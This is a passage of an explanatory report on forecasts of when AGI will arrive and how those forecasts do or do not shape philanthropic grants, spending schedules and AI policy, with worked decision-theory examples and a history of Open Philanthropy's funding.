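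The researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether such a shift reflects evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The distance has not been constant, since the median was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. But the 2026 panel's conditional median is also 24 years away, and both it and the 2023 figure fall within the habitual range. If the next few surveys also put the milestone about 24 years ahead, habit will look like the better explanation.

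### Who takes part

The tournament's organizers recruited partly through the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about AI. The announcement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Experts who chose to spend four months discussing human extinction probably took the danger more seriously than their colleagues did, and may have expected powerful AI sooner.

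Selecting superforecasters could bias a panel the other way. They earned the title on questions that resolve within a few years, where expecting little change is often right, and few of them specialise in AI. But forecasters with good records don't always predict late dates. In January 2023 Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, compared with the tournament superforecasters' 1% three months earlier. ChatGPT had been released in between, and Samotsvety used a different definition of AGI, passing a Turing test against a strong human opponent. These differences may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of thirty.

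Members of the newer panel were chosen for their standing in their fields. Most of its economists are professors, and its policy group includes staff from organisations such as RAND and Epoch AI, some of whom work on AI forecasts. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to respond than others, and found similar response rates in most groups. That check can't correct for a bias that most AI researchers share, such as optimism about their own field.

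### Can short-range accuracy identify the best long-range forecasters?

Missed forecasts can discredit the reasoning behind them. Anyone who expected AGI to arrive late because they thought training budgets would stay below $300 million until 2050 now needs another argument. But rising spending doesn't weaken the argument that AGI requires a breakthrough money can't buy.

The institute divided tournament participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risks. This is weak evidence about AGI dates, since the test concerned risks and most of the questions were not about AI. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant, but there are few of them, and forecasts on them tend to be right or wrong together.

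*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for forecasting tournaments, recommended keeping strict scoring for short-range questions and trying new methods for long-range ones. One such method rewards participants for predicting other participants' answers. Organisers can score these predictions immediately, and people who make them well also tend to forecast short-range questions accurately. But if the whole group underestimates AI, the highest scores go to the people who best predict that underestimate.

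AI forecasts can take decades to resolve, and the outcome may reveal little about which forecasters were more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the extreme case. If humanity survives to 2100, hardly anyone will have learned whether the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI was better than the superforecasters' 0.4%. AGI forecasts are easier to tell apart, but mainly if AGI comes early. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and its AI experts gave 9%. On these forecasts alone, someone who trusts both groups equally should raise their trust in the experts from 50% to 90% if he does, but their trust in the superforecasters to only 52% if he doesn't. For 2050, the superforecasters gave 20.5% and all experts together gave 45.5%. Someone who trusts those two groups equally should raise their trust in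 the superforecasters to only 59% if there is still no AGI by then.

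## How should a timeline forecast change which grants and policies come first?

A funder can't use a probability of AGI by 2036 to choose between grants without an estimate of what each would achieve if AGI arrived early and if it arrived late. Halpern saw this gap in the draft. He didn't find the probability very interesting in itself, because people want it for making decisions. Davidson replied with a small hypothetical choice for which two reasonable decision rules give opposite answers.

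### Expected utility and regret

In Davidson's example, a funder decides whether to invest in AI safety research. The numbers represent how much good each choice does.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in safety | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which weights the value of each result by its probability. If p is the chance that AGI is near, investing is worth 3p and not investing is worth 1, so the funder should invest only if p is above one in three.

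Davidson then imagines five equally credible views. In four, AGI is far away, and in the fifth it is near. Averaging them gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, so investing is worth 0.6 and the funder should not invest.

Halpern preferred a rule based on regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2012) calculate the expected regret of every action under each view and multiply it by the weight given to that view. They then choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. In Davidson's example, all the weights are equal. Investing has a regret of 1 under the four "far" views, and not investing has a regret of 2 under the "near" view, so the rule selects investing.

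Expected utility suits a foundation that makes many grants, because such a foundation can accept frequent failures in return for a better total. But it uses only the average of the five views, which hides the disagreement that worried Halpern. The regret rule keeps that disagreement in the calculation. Evidence changes the weights, as in Davidson's hyperprior. If only one view is left, the regret rule gives the same answers as expected utility.

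One problem with the regret rule is that it ignores how many views agree. If all views have equal weight, the funder should still invest when 99 are "far" and one is "near". Another problem is that the answer depends on how the funder divides up the views. In the 2013 version of the paper, the highest weight is always 1. If the funder merges the four "far" views into one that is four times as credible as the "near" view, the "near" view has a weight of only 1/4. The weighted regret of not investing then falls from 2 to 0.5, so under the rule the funder should no longer invest.

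*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) notes that regret can also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the funder could also pay for scholarships worth 0 if AGI is near and 3 if it is far away. The worst regret is then 3 for safety research, 3 for scholarships and 2 for doing neither. Adding scholarships has switched the rule's choice from safety research to doing neither, even though the rule doesn't choose scholarships.

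With Davidson's payoffs, the two rules give the same answer for his forecast. The highest chance of AGI by 2036 in any version behind his central estimate is about 16%, which gives not investing an expected regret of 0.32. Investing has a regret of 1 under the version in which AGI is impossible. If the funder keeps that version at full weight, the regret rule favours investing only if some other view gives AGI more than a 50% chance. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues might meet that condition, since they estimated a 35–65% chance that AI better than the best human experts would arrive before 2028. A funder who follows Halpern therefore has to decide how much weight their forecast deserves.

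The choice depends on the payoffs as much as on the decision rule. If investing does no good when AGI is far away, then at Karnofsky's 10% chance that AGI is near, it has the higher expected utility only if it does more than ten times as much good as the alternative in that case. At Davidson's 8%, it must do more than 12.5 times as much.

### Break-even points

Most grants would do some good whenever AGI arrives, but the date can change which grant does more. In a hypothetical example, a funder must choose between a talent programme and a rapid policy team. The talent programme is worth 2 if AGI comes early, because few of its students will have finished training, and 10 if it comes late. The policy team is worth 6 if AGI comes early and 3 if it comes late, because much of its advice will be out of date by then.

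If p is the chance of early arrival, the talent programme is worth 2p + 10(1 − p) and the policy team is worth 6p + 3(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 7/11, or about 64%. If p is lower, the funder should choose the talent programme.

The funder may also think a given benefit matters more if AGI comes early, perhaps because the danger is greater. If early benefits count m times as much as late ones, the break-even chance is 7/(7 + 4m).

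| How many times as much early benefits count | Chance of early arrival above which the policy team is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 7 | 20% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 57 | 3% |

A forecast affects this choice only if its plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point. When early benefits count triple, the funder should choose the talent programme at 1%, 8% and 18%, so Davidson's whole range leads to the same grant. Further work on whether the right figure is 8% or 12% would not change that decision, but the gap between his estimates and the 2026 forecasts is wide enough to change it.

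Mistakes close to the break-even point also do little harm. With early benefits counting triple, a funder who estimates 40% when 35% is right picks the policy team and loses about 4% of the better grant's value. A funder who estimates 3% when 80% is right picks the talent programme and loses more than half.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models how fast funders should spend under two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. In the model, a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could gain 20% to 40% by switching to the right one and changing the spending plan. A funder who moved the weight on either forecast by less than ten percentage points gained little or nothing.

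The payoffs deserve similar scrutiny. If the talent programme is worth 6 instead of 10 when AGI comes late, the break-even chance falls from 64% to 43%, even though nobody's timeline has changed.

### The case for aiming at early arrival

Several arguments support giving early benefits more weight. If AGI arrives soon, people will have had less time to make it safe and fewer funders will have joined in, so each grant will make up a larger share of the total effort. Grantmakers also have a better idea of which systems and companies they will be dealing with in that case.

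Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put some of these arguments into a formula. He compared work on the safety problem if AI arrives within 20 years with work on the problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years away. The value of a little extra work on the early problem, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

- how likely early arrival is compared with later arrival, for which the median estimate was 0.22;
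- how relevant today's work would be to each problem, for which the median was 1.5 in favour of the early one;
- how much work the later problem will eventually receive compared with the early one, for which the median was 10.

The last ratio is based on the assumption that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of research then adds ten times as much to the chance of solving a problem that receives a tenth of the work. The product of the ratios is 3.3, which favours the early problem even though Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

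Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work. If a grant makes a field 1% larger today, the field stays 1% larger as it grows. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

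The estimates came from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The first model gives about 0.1 using their lowest answers throughout and about 150 using their highest. Cotton-Barratt accepted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

Davidson's forecast supports work on the early problem more strongly than its 8% chance of AGI by 2036 suggests. It gives AGI only another 12% chance between then and 2100, so the first ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, the two models give 10 and 2, and both favour early work. The ratio leaves out the 80% chance of no AGI this century because it affects both kinds of work equally, but that chance still matters to a funder comparing AI with other causes.

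The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also argued that short timelines are more neglected, but *Timelines to what* reports that he puts the important decisions later than his forecast might suggest. He gives a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by March 2031, but assigns only 40% of "decision importance" to the years up to 2032 and another 40% to the years after 2036. On that view, a grantmaker who treats the arrival date as a deadline may be using the wrong date, and a student who spends 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree misses less than the forecast alone implies.

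Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the argument on different grounds. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared how good the future would be if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming people avoided losing control to AI. Two of its researchers estimated the chances of avoiding four other failures, including extreme concentration of power, and multiplied them together. Both put the value of the future highest in the 2035 scenario. Very fast development makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while authoritarian governments have more influence if automation comes later.

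By the researchers' estimates, someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 29% to 54% more there than in the 2035 scenario. In one comparison with 2045, a researcher's estimates multiply to 0.16, not the printed 0.14, and correcting this lowers the threshold from 93% to about 75%. The researchers call the work rough and say that estimates made on another day could easily have favoured 2027.

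Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably can't, because if AGI arrives in 2027 there won't be time to build organisations that can use tens of billions of dollars. So Forethought recommends that funders trying to prevent a takeover concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. For work that would improve the future after people avoid a takeover, it tentatively favours 2045.

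If a foundation's money reduces risk equally in 2027 and 2035, Forethought's estimates imply that early benefits should count only 65–78% as much as late ones. In the invented choice, the policy team is then the better grant only if the chance of early arrival is above about 70%, compared with 37% when early benefits count triple. Two funders with the same timeline can therefore make opposite grants because they weight early benefits differently, and a better forecast won't settle their disagreement.

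### Spreading grants across dates

Even forecasters known for expecting AGI soon allow for much later dates. A distribution that Kokotajlo published before his November 2026 update had a median of 2030 for AI as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. By US presidential term, the chances were 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. On this forecast, a funder who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

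A moderate chance of early arrival also removes only a moderate share of a slow project's expected value. If a book takes five years to have any influence, and there is a one in five chance that AI transforms the world before then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. The best available project is often several times as good as the next, so a 20% loss may not change the ranking. It does when a fast project is nearly as good, or when early benefits count for much more.

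Diminishing returns are another reason for a foundation to divide its money. In the hypothetical choice, each grant is all or nothing, but if each programme's benefit grows with the square root of its budget, quadrupling the budget only doubles the benefit, and the best plan funds both programmes.

| Chance of early arrival | Best share for the rapid policy team | Best share for the talent programme |
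|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11% | 89% |
| 30% | 21% | 79% |
| 50% | 36% | 64% |
| 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 31% |

These shares count early and late benefits equally. When the forecast changes, only part of the budget now moves, so there is no break-even point at which the whole plan reverses. Raising the forecast from 8% to 30% moves about a tenth of the budget.

The shares should apply to all funders' combined grants. If others already pay for nine rapid policy teams, a foundation that wants a balanced field might put its entire budget into training. Some work planned for one AGI date is also useful if AGI arrives at another. Forethought notes that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can move to other problems if AGI takes longer.

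The case for variety is weaker for projects that depend on present conditions. A grant that relies on contacts at today's leading AI companies could lose most of its value by 2035 if other companies or a government take the lead. Founding a research field is slower, but it doesn't depend on guessing who will lead AI development.

### Spending now or saving

A funder can also invest the money and spend it later. Whether this is wise depends on the return on investment, how fast other funders' spending grows, and the chance that AGI arrives before the money has been used. The simplest assumption about diminishing returns is that a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to total spending that year. A dollar saved for T years is then worth

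(1 + r)^T × (1 − p) / (1 + g)^T

times as much as a dollar spent today. Here r is the yearly return, g is the yearly growth in others' spending and p is the chance of being too late. The table gives the result for ten years. Growth of 15% is within the 10–25% a year that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, from which much of the funding for AI safety has come.

| Return and growth in others' spending | 3% chance of being too late | 50% chance of being too late |
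|---|---|---|
| 7% return, no growth | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 7% return, 15% growth | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 20% return, 15% growth | 1.5 | 0.77 |

Values above 1 favour saving. In the first and last rows, the decision depends on the timeline forecast, but when others' spending grows much faster than the investment, the funder should spend now under either forecast.

Economists who study "patient" philanthropists, those who care as much about people in the distant future as about people today, often advise them to save. Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) concluded that such donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) reached a different answer by adding a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive.

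In their model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence over developers. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% more research. Influence fades, losing half its value in about 2.8 years. Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer program then searches for the spending plan with the highest value of

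U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of a good outcome if it arrives then. The discount rate d, which Cook set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival in 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
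|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The table shows the average share of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Ranges appear where the text gives more than one figure for the same case. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%, less than any result in the table.

The best plan depends most on the timeline in the hard case because of the S-shaped curve. A little preparedness barely helps with a hard problem, so a funder with decades to go should save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI will probably arrive by 2030, there is no time to save that much. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success by 39% with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

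The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook set some of them after five minutes' thought. It leaves out research funded by others, an omission its creators considered the model's biggest weakness for long timelines, and it assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. Trammell thought the general approach was right but that errors in the model made its numbers unreliable. The starting budget was also out of date within weeks. More than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the model's recommended spending rate is lower when there is less money.

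*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also found, using an earlier model, that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. That model gave some value to money left over after AGI. An earlier draft gave it none and called for far more spending. Cook and Corlouer's model also gives it none, so different assumptions about the value of leftover money may explain part of the gap between 5% and 35%.

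That question became central to a debate in 2026. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill told Davidson, by then a colleague at Forethought, that donors should not treat AGI as a deadline for spending. He argued that large donors who expect transformative AI could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 by investing it. They could then spend most of it while AI was rapidly improving itself, when they could use AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. He thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors, and worried that the case would fail if effective giving requires years of practical experience that AI can't shorten.

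*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, replies that future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. It gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving a trillion dollars a year, which would make the donor's share 1%. Judged by share of funding, waiting does more good only if all philanthropy together achieves more than 50 times as much in the later year.

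MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommended 30–50%, arguing that new organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors learn by giving. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly urges individuals and small grantmakers to support neglected projects before a large amount of new money arrives.

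The blogger thezvi, quoted in a comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, said that anyone expecting an intelligence explosion soon should "spend down your philanthropic money as quickly as possible". Much of the disagreement is about values and risk, so people who accept the same timeline could still disagree about when to spend. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so influence during the explosion is worth a great deal. For a donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe at the start of the explosion, money that arrives during it may be too late.

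### Policies for an uncertain date

Governments face a similar choice, but laws take longer to change than grants and may burden people who didn't agree to them. Some useful measures can't be hurried. Forethought's examples are building a community of AI safety researchers in China and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need a decade to reach influential ones. A reader commenting on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds preparations for nuclear war and pandemics, such as testing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. These would have to begin well before AGI to be ready when it arrives.

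Whether a policy helps or harms can depend on when AGI arrives. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may slow its AI companies for a few years, but over a decade they may also encourage China to build a stronger chip industry. If such a policy is worth 5 when AGI comes early and −2 when it comes late, it is worth adopting only if the chance of early arrival is above 2/7, or about 29%. A government could reduce this dependence on the forecast by reviewing the restrictions every few years.

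Making a rule take effect only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability can also lower the chance of AGI needed to justify it. For example, a rule might cost 2 a year and prevent harm worth 30 if it is in force when AGI arrives. Adopting it now would cost 20 over ten years. If AGI could arrive only at the end of that period, the rule would be worthwhile if the chance of AGI were above 67%. The government could instead pay 0.2 a year for testing and staff, and bring the full rule into force when systems cross the threshold, about three years before AGI. The full rule would then cost 6. If the tests give that warning 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm, the expected benefit is 0.7 × (30 − 6) = 16.8 for each case in which AGI arrives. Testing and staff cost 2 over the ten years, so the plan is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 12%.

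The trigger lets people with very different timelines support the same law, but it makes reliable tests much more important. If the tests give enough warning only 10% of the time, the required chance rises from 12% to 83%. A law tied to METR's time horizons, for example, would have lost its reliable measure once the strongest models passed 16 hours. Developers might also withhold the evidence.

The government must do the slow work in advance as well. In Davidson's 2023 model, about three years pass between AI that can do a fifth of human work and full automation. If passing a law takes two years and setting up an agency takes another two, a government that waits until AI can do a fifth of human work will finish a year after full automation. If it has already passed the law and hired the staff, it only needs to confirm that systems have crossed the threshold.

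Cook and Corlouer tested a related idea, a "fire alarm", which is a short period in which funders know that AGI is about to arrive. In their model, a six-month alarm during which funders could spend 10% of their money raised the measure of success by 36%. The alarm also increased how much funders should spend beforehand. Cook later conceded that this part of the model was "subtly problematic" and that he hadn't recalculated it, so the 36% is doubtful.

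Bostrom (2026) also favours timing decisions by AI capability instead of by date. He modelled when to develop superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. For many combinations of assumptions, the best plan was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warned that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The conclusion about moving quickly depends on setting aside future generations, and a funder who gives them weight could accept more delay to reduce the risk.

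A third group of measures is useful no matter when AGI arrives. Examples are independent testing of AI systems, better computer security, and officials who understand the technology. A government can justify them without choosing a timeline if their benefits exceed their costs in both the early and the late case.

A measure that passes that test may still not be the best use of limited money or political attention. Suppose the funder choosing between the talent programme and the rapid policy team could also fund a testing centre worth 5 whether AGI comes early or late. If early and late benefits count equally, the centre is the best of the three only when the chance of early arrival is between 62.5% and 67%. Below that range the talent programme is worth more, and above it the policy team is. The centre would have to be worth more than 10 to be the best choice at every probability.

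## Did the forecasts change what was funded or legislated?

A break-even calculation shows how a forecast could change a funder's choice of grants, but only historical evidence can show whether one ever did. Much of that evidence comes from funders explaining why they wanted forecasts, or from staff and grantees recalling years later how much the forecasts had mattered. Dated grant records are better evidence, but a funder might have made the same grants without any forecast.

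### Grants made before the reports

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) lists 37 grants that at least partly supported AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy made one in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020.

All 37 came before Davidson's report of March 2021, and at least 20 came before Cotra released her draft in September 2020. The long reports therefore can't be why Open Philanthropy entered the field, although Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years might be. The jump in 2020 came in the same year as Cotra's draft, but Open Philanthropy attributes such swings to staff time and, above all, to which opportunities its staff find.

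Under the criteria it gave in 2020, staff asked whether a grant would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, which they expected in "the coming decades". The criteria don't include a date. Their main worry was that they often couldn't tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

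The same account gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, for an expected value of 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20. Timing alone would halve a grant's value only if there were a 50% chance that AGI would arrive before the work could help. Cotra gave transformative AI less than a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so for many policy grants in 2020, whether the work would help or harm was a bigger problem than when AI would arrive.

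The grants are consistent with a wide range of AI timelines. Some paid for scholarships and career advice, which take years to have an effect. Others paid for training and advice for governments through the Wilson Center and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy also funded research relevant to timelines before its own staff wrote the main reports. In 2016 and 2018 it gave grants to AI Impacts, whose data on mathematical conjectures Davidson later used.

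### How Karnofsky combined the forecasts

In an online question session in early 2021, Kokotajlo doubted that even moving everyone's median forecast from 2050 to 2032 would matter much, because people choose their work mostly for other reasons. Ajeya Cotra replied that the difference was large and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She added that staff there were looking for arguments that could convince them of much earlier dates than hers.

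Later in 2021 Karnofsky combined the reports and surveys into one forecast for general readers. His milestone was AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The table shows his forecast next to his summaries of the three main numerical sources.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI experts | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
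| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's forecast | More than 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

In 2022 a team of volunteers red-teamed this synthesis, meaning they deliberately looked for faults. They found that Karnofsky had read his sources accurately and that his forecast was reasonable, but that he hadn't explained how much weight he gave each source. They also pointed out that six of the nine pieces linked in his summary table were analyses by Open Philanthropy, the funder where he was then co-chief executive. Karnofsky had disclosed this.

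The missing weights can be roughly estimated. For 2100, the surveys and the biological anchors average 75%. Giving Davidson's 20% a weight of w lowers this to 75 − 55w, which equals Karnofsky's two-thirds if w is about 0.15. Equal weights would have given 57%. For 2060, a weight much above 0.15 would have lowered the answer clearly below 50%. Karnofsky probably used judgment instead of a formula, and he said that his best guesses were similar to Cotra's. Still, Davidson's report can't have had much influence on his forecast for the later dates.

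After Davidson's 2023 model came out, a critic complained that Open Philanthropy's staff seemed to give the semi-informative priors report far too much weight. The critic believed that Open Philanthropy's timelines were two to three times as long as those of the median safety researcher. The critic also thought the report's method had failed because it hadn't predicted AI that could pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

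The criticism of the method has some merit. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the method gives less than a 1% chance of success between 2021 and 2023. Even the optimistic 1/50 gives only 2.6%. Passing a Turing test is much easier than achieving AGI, though, so it might deserve a higher starting probability. But the critic called this account of the funder's thinking "very crude" and offered no example of a grant that depended on the report. Judging by his figures, Karnofsky, at least, gave the report little weight.

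### Funders who paid for criticism

The Future Fund's 2022 contest shows more precisely how much a forecast would have to change before a funder expected to act differently. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier prompted Davidson's report, gave the fund's starting probabilities but presented them as his own. In the contest, AGI meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, or AI with a comparably large effect on the world.

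| Statement | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 prize for moving it down to | $500,000 prize for moving it up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Someone develops AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Loss of control over AGI destroys humanity or most of its potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Lowering the probability of AGI by the end of 2042 from 20% to 10% takes evidence that is 2.25 times more likely to be seen if AGI arrives after 2042 than if it arrives earlier. Raising the probability to 45% takes evidence that favours the earlier dates by a factor of 3.3. To win $1.5 million, an entrant had to move it below 3%, which takes a factor of about 8 in favour of later dates, or above 75%, which takes a factor of about 12 in favour of earlier ones. The fund required large changes because they would have clearer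 consequences for its work, and Beckstead wrote that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

Beckstead's explanation of the 20% is one of the few documents in which a grantmaker says how they used Davidson's report in a forecast. He called Davidson's version of the method the best and cited its 8% probability of AGI by 2036. He also wrote that he had long believed a prior of this kind gives AGI a substantial chance within 20 years, so the report didn't create that view, though it may have made it more precise.

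His final forecast was also higher than Davidson's. He described a yearly probability that falls from now until 2100, when it is about half what it was at the start. If it falls linearly and adds up to 60% by 2100, the total is about 20% by 2043, which matches the figure he stated, and about 14% by the end of 2036.

Because the fund would be judging challenges to its own beliefs, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and recommend extra prizes. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, so nobody learned whether the arrangement worked. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

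Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and did pay. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries on timelines and catastrophic risk. Six winners shared $225,000:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope won $50,000 for an essay denying that human evolution is evidence for a sudden and dangerous jump in AI abilities.
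- David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default.
- Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 for using reference classes, as Davidson had, to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.
- Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably not an existential danger.
- Alex Bates won $25,000 for an analysis of how uncertain inputs affect estimates of AI risk.

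Halperin and colleagues make the argument that bears most directly on when advanced AI will arrive. People who expect AI to soon make them rich or kill them have less reason to save, so widespread belief in either outcome should push up long-term interest rates. Rates had not risen enough to suggest that many people expected either.

Schukraft announced a separate award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters expected AGI much later than AI experts did. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, but had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

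Yudkowsky later complained that all the contest money had gone to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. The six titles are consistent with his complaint, since none suggests an argument for earlier dates or greater danger. But the contest invited people to challenge a funder that already considered AI dangerous, so many entries may have argued for longer timelines or lower risk. The judges said they didn't agree with everything in the winning essays and that another panel might have chosen differently.

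The announcement doesn't mention any probability or budget that changed because of an entry. One reader commenting on the forum copy asked whether any of the essays had changed a panellist's mind, and how. Another objected that Open Philanthropy seemed to be treating AI as less urgent at the worst possible moment. The contest shows that the funder would pay for criticism, but it is harder to establish whether the funder acted on any.

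### A forecasting programme opens and closes

Open Philanthropy made forecasting one of its official funding areas in early 2024, with two full-time staff. Its AI governance team had previously handled forecasting grants, which went to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, among others. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) wrote that the program aimed to improve high-stakes decisions, and acknowledged not yet knowing which kinds of project would do so. Later that year, Open Philanthropy granted about $1.07 million for an expert forecasting panel.

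Coefficient Giving closed the separate fund on 30 March 2026, after a little over two years, but still makes its most important forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Its grantmakers also still make probabilistic predictions about their own grants, such as whether a project will reach its goals. They can check many of these predictions within a few years and learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with a forecast of AGI by 2100.

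The funder's capacity for long reports also shrank. The Worldview Investigations team, which had handled reports such as Davidson's, wound down in 2025 because its members left for other jobs. A separate team that set priorities among catastrophic risks closed the same year. Its last head said the team had never found a clear role because the grantmakers in each area had more expertise and better contacts.

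### The 2025 dispute

Yudkowsky (2025) thought the forecasts had done damage. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he claimed that two mistaken beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT. One was that AGI was probably at least 30 years away, which he associated with Cotra's report. The other was that AI had less than a 10% chance of causing ruin, which he associated with a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%.

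Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of the risk had directed substantial amounts of money, or that Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted their views. He would not accept evidence that staff had merely discussed other views or conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. His own evidence included his recollection that Open Philanthropy staff had told him the two reports were representative, and that his institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views.

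The most direct reply appears to be by Buck Shlegeris, in the longer discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the website LessWrong. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy helped to start. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He wrote that many of the staff either held such views themselves or thought grants could do more good if AGI came early.

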